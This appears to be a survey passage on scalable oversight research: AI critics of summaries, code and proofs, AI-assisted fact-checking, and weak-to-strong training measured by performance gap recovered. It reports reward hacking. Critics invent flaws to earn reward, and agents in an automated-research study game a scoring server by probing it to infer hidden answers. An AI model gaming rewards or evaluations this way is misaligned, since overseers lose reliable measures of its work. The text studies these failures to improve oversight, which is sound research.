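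Raters might list more flaws only because they accepted false criticism. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But assisted raters wrote more critiques in total, so they also recorded more invalid ones. A rough calculation gives 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without.

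Before the summary task, Saunders and colleagues tried one closer to what training requires, in which a rater chooses the better of two answers. Critiques written by people made raters more accurate, but any improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The success with summaries is therefore stronger evidence that critics help people find flaws than that they improve verdicts. Most of the additional flaws raters found with the critiques were minor, and raters could evaluate these summaries reasonably well without help.

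### Recognising a flaw without being able to explain it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to each question, then chose between them in three ways. The first was random choice, which measures how well the model produces answers. The second used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. For the third, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the flaw was real and how serious it was. On artificial tasks with known answers, a program made this judgment instead.

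Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and never objects to a right answer. Of its wrong answers, it recognises 80% but can explain the error in only 50%. If it gives two independent answers to each question, choosing between them at random gives 60% accuracy, using the errors it recognises to choose gives 79.2%, and using only the errors it can explain gives 72%. The 7.2-point gap between the last two comes from errors the model recognises but cannot explain.

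| Task | What a critique has to name | Which worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw that a person accepts | Recognition |
| Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula | A part of the formula that the values fail to satisfy | Recognition |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Explanation |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Explanation, according to the paper's appendix |
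| Answering two questions about a passage | The question with the wrong answer, and the right answer | Explanation |

Both recognition and explanation beat random choice except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Explanation had an advantage on the artificial tasks because a program checked each critique, so a model could guess which digit was wrong and the program would discard a mistaken guess. Recognition still worked better on the logic task, where anyone can check a named part of a formula but the critic has to find the flawed part first.

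On summaries, the gap between models' ability to recognize flawed work and their ability to explain the flaws stayed about the same as models grew. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might identify a summary's author by the writing style and predict that the summary is flawed because that person often makes mistakes. The prediction would be justified, but the model would have no specific flaw to show the judge.

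When a model recognizes a flaw but doesn't explain it, oversight is limited because the judge gets only a verdict and has to trust the model, and a dishonest model can reject a good answer as easily as a bad one. If the judge ignores unexplained verdicts, answers with unexplained flaws earn full reward. A developer could use the model's verdicts directly as the reward, but training the model to give accurate verdicts requires reliable labels. If nobody knows about a security weakness, raters will label code containing it as safe, and the model will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the weakness in a way that people could confirm.

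Better models also write answers that are harder to criticise. Raters found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. Even among summaries with a known flaw, critics produced helpful critiques less often when a larger model had written the summary. This is probably because models stop making the most obvious mistakes first as they improve. When a model critiques its own answer, it may lack the knowledge to spot a remaining mistake, because the same knowledge would have prevented it. In this experiment, larger models improved as critics faster than their answers became harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether this would continue if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

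### Inserted and naturally occurring bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the newer training method to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, mostly on short Python programs that ChatGPT had written and contractors had sabotaged with subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if reporting it in a code review and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Because raters had a known bug to look for when they compared critiques, they agreed with each other more often.

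The researchers tested CriticGPT on newly inserted bugs and on naturally occurring ones, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught. The inserted bugs were more serious and harder for people to find. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of them than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per program. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

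On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by contractors 62.8% of the time. A person had already caught each of these bugs, so this test leaves out the bugs that people miss, where a critic would matter most. The inserted bugs partly fill this gap, but they differ from the mistakes models usually make, and CriticGPT learned not to report kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted.

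McAleese and colleagues tested whether critics could explain bugs that a model fails to recognise. They trained other models only to classify programs as sabotaged or not, then took the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of those cases, so a verdict without an explanation isn't always a better measure of what a model can detect than a critique, although it was for summaries.

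### Invented bugs and the people who filter them

CriticGPT's critiques contained invented bugs and trivial complaints more often than people's did, though less often than ChatGPT's. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could make critiques longer or shorter by adjusting how they searched among drafts, but they didn't know which balance of real and false bugs would be best for training.

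Some of CriticGPT's comments are easy to confirm. One program was meant to open only files inside the directory "/safedir", and it checked whether a file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that directories with similar names would pass. A reader can confirm this with "/safedir_old", which begins with the same characters but is a different directory. In another example, CriticGPT criticised an encryption program for its choice of library name and for ignoring an authentication tag. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of its comments on this program is false but do not say which, and a reader who doesn't know the library would have trouble telling.

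Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but less often added their own. These joint critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. Raters preferred the joint critiques to those of people working alone 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT's critiques, so by this measure adding a person to the critic made no detectable improvement.

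The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered its rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique found such a problem in only 6% of them. But the 24% applies only to answers the critic had objected to. If it objected to a quarter of the answers, it would have led people to such problems in 6% of all of them, the same share that second raters found without a critic.

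In a more direct test of verdicts, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that didn't, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers had needed many attempts to get wrong solutions that could fool people, and an early critic writing one critique per solution couldn't find the errors in them. Elasky and colleagues later got clear gains on the same kind of problem with much newer critics and model judges. Knowing the kind of task therefore isn't enough to predict whether critiques will help without some measure of the critic's ability on it.

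### Checking that a flaw in a proof exists

Training can encourage a critic to invent flaws even when its verdicts are right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to list the problems in a mathematical proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the reward depends only on the score, a model that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if the gap it describes doesn't exist. They therefore trained a second model, on expert ratings of critiques, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. With *s* as the expert's score for the proof, *s′* as the critic's score and *m* as the second model's rating of the critique, the reward became

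$$R = (1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

provided that the critique followed the required format. A correct score supported only by imaginary flaws now earns nothing if the second model notices.

After this training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model supplied both the quality ratings and part of the reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write critiques that this model rates highly. Shao and colleagues also report that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, and that models learn to confirm flaws from fewer examples. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced expert labelling with many independent critiques of each proof, and gave a proof a low score only when the second model confirmed enough of the objections. They say these labels agreed well with expert judgements. Experts gave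 the final system 118 out of 120 points on a university mathematics competition.

Stricter checking can reject sound proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an ordinary AI check caught 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs. A check that treated each step as doubtful until justified caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. In *QED* (2026), the checker in a system for open research problems accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. Experts accepted all 17, but with so few, the true share of bad proofs among those accepted could be as high as about 16%. The result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound. When a system can easily generate another proof, rejecting a good one may be worthwhile to avoid wasting an expert's time on a bad one.

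### When a comment is worth reading

False alarms cost more when a busy person has to deal with them. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI team describes a code reviewer that it trained to make fewer but more reliable comments. They weigh the benefit of a correct comment against the cost of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage if it is false, the comment is worth making when

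$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, and a false alarm sets the work back five minutes on top of the time spent checking it. If checking a comment takes five minutes, the comment is worthwhile when it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. If checking takes 45 minutes, the threshold rises to 77%.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that false alarms from an automatic check on a model's code matter less during training, because no developer has to read them. The experiment that trained Qwen on mathematics gives this some support, since the solver kept improving even as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

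The deployed reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, which let it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw only the proposed change. At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This measures accuracy only indirectly, since an author may accept a needless change or ignore a real bug. Authors acted on 53% of comments on code written by people and 46% of comments on code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. When the reviewer had less computation, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both, but these differences are consistent with a model having more trouble seeing its own mistakes.

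Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change went in, and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The 64.2% figure is more relevant to oversight because the original review had missed those bugs.

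The reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of a program. On a company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The benchmark measures how many bugs a reviewer catches. It doesn't penalise false alarms or test whether the comments help people make better decisions. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and didn't save them time.

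A critic can also be smaller than the model it criticises. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that small critics, trained on examples from a much stronger model, raised the share of software problems solved by six larger coding agents by 5.6% to 16.0%. But the agents themselves used the critiques, so the result doesn't show that these critics would help a human judge.

The harm a mistaken comment does also depends on who receives it. ICML, a machine-learning conference, offered authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the January 2026 submission deadline and showed it only to them. Authors already know their paper's argument and can dismiss a mistaken objection without it affecting the paper's review.

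### Errors in long research reports

A claim in a research report may take hours to check, because the evidence is spread over many papers and no test can settle it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid among these some claims they already knew to be true or false, most of which they had made false by altering a sentence. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

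The specialists then reviewed objections from an AI agent that had searched the literature. When the agent disagreed with the recorded verdict, it had to supply evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. The published breakdown shows what happened with the first agent:

| Before the review | Share of hidden claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 28.0% | 80% of these |
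| Specialist right, agent wrong | 16.1% | 83% of these |
| Both right | 44.8% | All |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | None |

Together, the specialists and the agent were right 80.4% of the time, compared with about 73% for the agent alone. After two more rounds with stronger agents, accuracy reached 90.9%. Unlike the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online, the specialists scored higher than they would have by accepting every AI verdict. They knew the subject, and they had an opposing case with evidence to compare with their own.

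However, 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The high final score mostly reflects how well the specialists caught false claims and gives little information about how often they wrongly rejected true ones. The specialists also returned to the same reports several times, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. There was no comparison group that rechecked its verdicts without an agent to measure this effect.

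Checking an objection still took less time than checking a claim from scratch. Based on the published shares of working time, each disputed claim took about 55% as long to check in the first round of review as a claim had taken initially, and about 30% as long in later rounds. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to the specialists' growing familiarity with the material.

AI agents also took the specialists' place. A weaker agent reviewing a stronger one's evidence was about as accurate as the stronger agent reviewing the weaker one's. In these trials, the available evidence seemed to matter more than the reviewer's ability. But reviewers can't correct an error that nobody disputes. In the first round, the specialists and the agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of these errors.

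## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Critics and debaters can help only with errors that someone points out. Weak-to-strong training doesn't require anyone to find the weak model's errors. It leaves them in the labels and relies on the stronger model not to learn them. If the stronger model does learn them along with the task, people may not notice.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares three training runs: the weak supervisor on true answers, the larger student on the supervisor's labels, and a copy of the student on true answers, which sets the ceiling. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the supervisor and the much larger Qwen-14B as the student. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-2 was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%. PGR is therefore

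$$\frac{77.9 - 64.7}{93.4 - 64.7} = \frac{13.2}{28.7} \approx 0.46.$$

The same two models gave very different results on two other tasks:

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
| CosmosQA, commonsense questions about a short text | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about an article | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 |

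GPT-2, the supervisor, was about equally accurate on all three tasks, and the ceiling was 23 to 29 percentage points higher on each. The student recovered nearly half of that gap on one task and almost none on another, so neither the supervisor's accuracy nor the size of the gap can explain the difference.

Because PGR is a share, it also doesn't show how many points the student gained. When Lang, Huang and Li replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, which answered 83.8% of the SciQ questions correctly, PGR stayed at 0.45 but the student's gain fell from 13.2 points to 4.3.

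### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues had already found large differences between tasks in 2023. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions (on subjects from ethics to sentiment), chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling. In reward modelling, a model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred, and developers use its predictions as the reward in RLHF.

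| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student | Remedy that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even for very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some narrow gaps | PGR fell | Going through models of intermediate size |
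| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change or a slight rise | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

A capability gap can widen because the supervisor gets weaker or because the student gets stronger. On language questions, a weaker supervisor lowered PGR, while a stronger student raised it. On chess, both changes lowered it. Saying that the gap was too large therefore doesn't adequately explain a failure unless one also knows which model changed and on what task.

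The chess results also show a weakness of PGR. It compares the student with its supervisor, but the student was pretrained on many chess games and could already solve some puzzles. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse than the same model with no puzzle training, yet their PGR could still be positive.

The remedies worked on different tasks because they address different problems. On language questions, Burns and colleagues changed the training target to a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own verdict:

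$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{weak label} + \alpha\times\text{student's verdict}.$$

The weight α starts at zero, so the student first learns from the labels what the task is, and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct, but the student classifies it as correct. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student trains towards its own prediction. This method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size.

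Trusting the student's predictions is risky when they are wrong. In Lang, Huang and Li's experiment with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the same remedy raised PGR on SciQ from 0.46 to 0.61 but lowered it on BoolQ from 0.04 to −0.11, leaving the student less accurate than GPT-2. With the better supervisor, the remedy also raised PGR on BoolQ, from 0.18 to 0.33.

For chess, Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which a small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for an even larger one, and so on. Student models learned chess well when their supervisor was only slightly smaller, so several small steps worked better than one large one. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on reward modelling, where larger gaps between supervisor and student hadn't lowered the performance gap recovered (PGR).

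For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing it which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have taught the student something about good answers. They left open why reward modelling was so much harder than the language questions. This matters because, of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how developers would use weak labels.

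### Having the answer and not copying the mistakes

Burns and colleagues discuss two conditions for success. The strong model must already represent the right answer in a form that training can bring out, and it must not simply learn to predict the weak model's labels.

Evidence for the first condition comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On some of the language tasks, a probe trained on true answers was right 72% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe raised this to 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on true answers. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the right answer easier to extract from the model's activations, even where the model's output repeated the supervisor's mistake.

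The student may have seen many of these questions answered in its pretraining text, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. To test this, Burns and colleagues used image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised a stronger model with a ceiling of 74.9%. The student reached 64.2%, a PGR of 0.42. This suggests that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, though it does need features that separate the categories.

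Whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern it can learn. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors fall at random. A student that always gives the true answer agrees with 70% of the labels, and no general rule can agree with more. With enough examples, training on the labels therefore teaches the student to give the true answer. But if the supervisor errs on exactly the longest 30% of questions, a student can match every label by learning to be wrong on long questions.

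Burns and colleagues tested whether the pattern of errors matters by training strong student models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. The students' results varied widely. In a related test, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's features for science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly and barely improved on it. When the labels had random errors at the same rate instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

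They also kept the labels the same but made them as easy as possible to copy, by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question in a sentence beginning "I think this is". PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Rewarding the student's confidence gave a PGR of only 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original questions.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. However, the supervisors were small language models, and the students had not learned in pretraining to predict such models' mistakes. A capable model may be very good at predicting human mistakes because it learns from vast amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that their results could therefore be too optimistic.

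The student also copied more of the weak model's errors as training went on. When the gap between the two models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have given a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end. Finding that peak requires true answers, as it did for the mathematics solver trained against a judge. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels gave only about a third of the improvement.

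### When disagreement measures improvement

If a student improves by not copying mistakes, then the amount by which it disagrees with its labels might show how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number. Let *d*(*f*, *g*) be the average squared difference between the answers of *f* and *g*. Then

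$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{supervisor}).$$

The student's gain over its supervisor is at least as large as its remaining disagreement with the supervisor.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, of all the functions the student could learn, it must learn the one with the lowest squared error against the weak labels, measured over the whole population of examples, not just a sample. Second, the functions it could learn must form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. Third, the true function must be in the set.

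For example, suppose a student's features correctly treat two houses as equivalent, so it must give both the same price. Each house's true price is 3, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the supervisor labels them 5 and 2. The student fits these labels best by predicting 3.5 for both. The supervisor's average squared error is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and the average squared disagreement between student and supervisor is (2.25 + 2.25)/2 = 2.25. The student's error is 0.25, which is the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. If the supervisor had labelled both houses 5, the student could have copied the labels perfectly, so the disagreement would have been zero and the student would have been no more accurate than the supervisor.

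A developer can measure the disagreement between student and supervisor without any true answers, but it indicates improvement only if the developer already knows that the student can represent the truth better than its supervisor can. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one labelled examples for the worse one, the disagreement matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, instead of how much better. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both models too little pretraining data, because the larger model then learned worse features than the smaller one.

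The theorem did help in choosing between supervisors in one test, where eight small models each supervised the same larger model in predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fats. Charikar and colleagues subtracted the disagreement from each supervisor's error and picked the student with the lowest result, which was also the most accurate. Calculating the supervisor's error requires some true answers. Each student's gain over its supervisor was smaller than the disagreement, by 0.04 to 0.17. For comparison, the supervisor's error minus the disagreement was about 0.9 to 1.2. A second theorem allows for such shortfalls by adding error terms for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the truth.

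*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the usual training loss. It also replaces the convex set with mixtures of *k* strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as *k* grows. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned single models in full, so neither guarantee applies directly to their main results.

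### When the labels teach nothing new

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a strong student model improves on its weak supervisor when it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without making further errors elsewhere.

Their example is a crude rule for labelling film reviews. The rule calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words. It then matches every label, including the wrong ones, and learns nothing about reviews that contain neither word. The rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" as positive, but it correctly labels paraphrases that call the film a horrible waste as negative. A student that works from a representation of the meaning, and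 so treats paraphrases alike, can't match the wrong label without getting many of the correctly labelled paraphrases wrong.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan derived an upper limit on the student's error. The limit depends on how closely the wrongly labelled examples are connected to correctly labelled ones, and on how consistently the student treats similar examples. For negative reviews, 11% of the rule's labels were wrong, the calculated limit was 5%, and the student's error was 4% in the worst of five runs. For positive reviews, 33% of the labels were wrong and the limit was 37%, so the limit didn't guarantee any improvement. The student's error was 35%, slightly worse than the rule's.

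The calculation distinguished the success from the failure, but those were only two cases. It also requires true answers, because measuring how the wrong labels connect to the others requires knowing which labels are wrong. For other tasks, one can still ask whether the student treats the supervisor's mistakes as exceptions to a pattern or as a pattern of their own.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains in more detail how a student can learn something its supervisor doesn't know. In its setup, some examples contain an easy clue, some a hard clue and some both. For example, a supervisor that recognises dogs only by their faces can correctly label photographs that show both a face and a tail, and from these the student can learn what a dog's tail looks like. The student can then recognise a dog from behind, which the supervisor can't. If no photograph showed both, the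 supervisor would be guessing whenever it saw a tail, and the student would learn nothing about tails from its labels.

The overlap between easy and hard clues is therefore a task property that might predict success. It also suggests why a supervisor that is right on easy questions may not be enough. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved overall but did no better on the hardest puzzles than with no training, and sometimes slightly worse. Easy puzzles may not contain the ideas that hard ones require, though nobody tested this explanation.

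Even with enough overlap, the result depends on the amount of data and training. Oh and colleagues ran a simulation in which 30% of the examples had only hard clues. The supervisor had to guess on those, so its accuracy was about 85%. With 75 examples, the student memorised the labels and did no better than the supervisor. With 2,000 examples, it also memorised the labels but did better on new examples, because it had also learned the hard clues. With 20,000 examples, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it fitted the wrong labels.

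The pattern was similar but much less pronounced on altered images of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so these figures are only weak evidence for the pattern.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training, based on theoretical limits for classification. It adds that the supervisor's probabilities should be well calibrated, so that answers it gives a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time.

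### From chat preferences to mathematics, code and a production model

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, as in reward modelling.

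Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. These were training on all the weak labels, training only on those the supervisor was confident about, drawing answers out of the student without labels, and training the student to write critiques for the supervisor. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days and raised it to 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000.

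The agents had no access to the true answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and use the resulting PGR, which a server calculated from the true answers, to choose their methods. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the true answer from the change in the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified such entries. But even without these exploits, the search used information that a developer wouldn't have when the model is better than every available supervisor. The PGR of 0.97 shows that the student had nearly all of the required ability and that some method could bring it out, but not that anyone could have identified that method from weak labels alone.

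Trying the methods on other tasks is a fairer test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on chat preferences and applied them to judging math and code solutions. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods.

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The one that reached 0.97 on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The second method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

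The second method relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. This is a method-specific form of the condition that the student already has the answer. It could have been checked in advance by measuring the untrained student's accuracy on code, which is easy if some true answers are available.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data on which chat responses people found more helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the full study, it was a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. The method that reached 0.97 therefore has no production result.

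Wen and colleagues tried correcting the weak labels before training on them. They asked the untrained student which of two responses was better, estimated how reliable the supervisor was on each kind of example, and combined the student's preference with that estimate to produce a corrected label. On the production data, the student's preferences were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked in the wrong way, since they had the model choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first. If so, the student may have had knowledge that the method failed to elicit.

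These results suggest that PGR on one task is a poor predictor of PGR on another. Chat preferences and production data on helpfulness look like nearly the same task, yet the method that worked on chat had no measurable effect on the production data, while the best method did almost as well on mathematics as on chat. The production test used different models as well as different data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The reason a method works does seem to carry over between tasks. A method that relies on the student's judgments before it is trained on the weak labels needs those judgments to be good, and a developer can check that on each new task.

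Mathematics and code also had shortcuts that didn't involve supervision. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and one agent told the student to always choose it. On code, agents ran the programs and read the results. These shortcuts also worked on the harder problems the researchers set aside for testing. A high PGR on such a task may therefore be weak evidence about tasks where nobody can run a test.

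### Choosing which questions need weak labels

If the student already knows some of the answers, its own answers may be better labels than the supervisor's. Lang, Huang and Li therefore train a classifier to estimate the probability that the student can answer a given question correctly. They get training examples for the classifier by having the student answer school science questions from the ARC dataset and comparing its answers with the true ones.

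During training, the student uses its own answer as the label whenever it assigns that answer a probability above 80%. Otherwise it uses the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows the resulting performance gap recovered (PGR) for two supervisors.

| Supervisor and task | Plain training | Rewarding confidence | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
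| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective labels did best in every row, including the one where rewarding confidence made results worse. Both methods let the student's predictions override the supervisor's labels, but rewarding confidence does so without checking whether the student's confidence is justified.

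The comparison is slightly unfair because the selective method uses true answers from ARC and the other two don't. Lang, Huang and Li tested how much this mattered by training the same classifier without using it to choose labels. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, PGR was 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. The extra data accounts for part of the improvement, and choosing the labels accounts for the rest. The order of the tasks didn't change, and even the best result on BoolQ closed less than half of the gap.

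The method can only be as good as its classifier, which has to work on tasks where no true answers exist. Lang, Huang and Li measured how often the classifier gave a higher probability to a question the student could answer than to one the student couldn't; guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Task | Classifier trained on the same task | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92% | 89% |
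| CosmosQA | 88% | 80% |
| BoolQ | 85% | 79% |
| Winogrande, commonsense puzzles | 73% | 64% |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 69% | 48% |

Lang, Huang and Li describe this as decent generalisation, which is true of the top three tasks. But the bottom two were also the hardest for the student, and on arithmetic the classifier trained on ARC did no better than guessing. Even a classifier trained on arithmetic itself reached only 69%. They didn't try weak-to-strong training on either of the bottom two tasks. On arithmetic, the ARC classifier couldn't have usefully separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones, so any wrong answer it scored above 80% would have become a training label.

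## Whether checking is easier than producing, task by task

Debate, critics and weak labels all depend on a judge who can tell right answers from wrong ones at least some of the time. Researchers usually hope that this is easier than producing right answers, which would let a judge supervise a more capable model. Sudoku is the standard example. A hard puzzle may take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, however hard the puzzle was.

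Sudoku shows a computational difference between solving and checking. This difference belongs to the task, so any judge can use the short check. Nobody has proved that puzzles of this kind must be harder to solve than to check, which is the open P versus NP question. Memory produces another difference, since someone who can't recall the capital of a country may still recognise it in a list. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates these two differences and adds an aesthetic one for work such as prose, where a reader can recognise quality without being able to produce it or measure it objectively.

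Researchers also use "generation-verification gap" for a difference between measured scores, whatever its cause, but they calculate it in two ways with opposite meanings. Elasky and colleagues subtract solving accuracy from checking accuracy, so a large gap is a good sign for oversight, although it did not predict where debate helped. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) takes the share of questions on which a model produces at least one right answer in many attempts, and subtracts the share on which a checker then picks a right one. A large gap on this measure is a bad sign, because the checker is missing right answers that the model produced.

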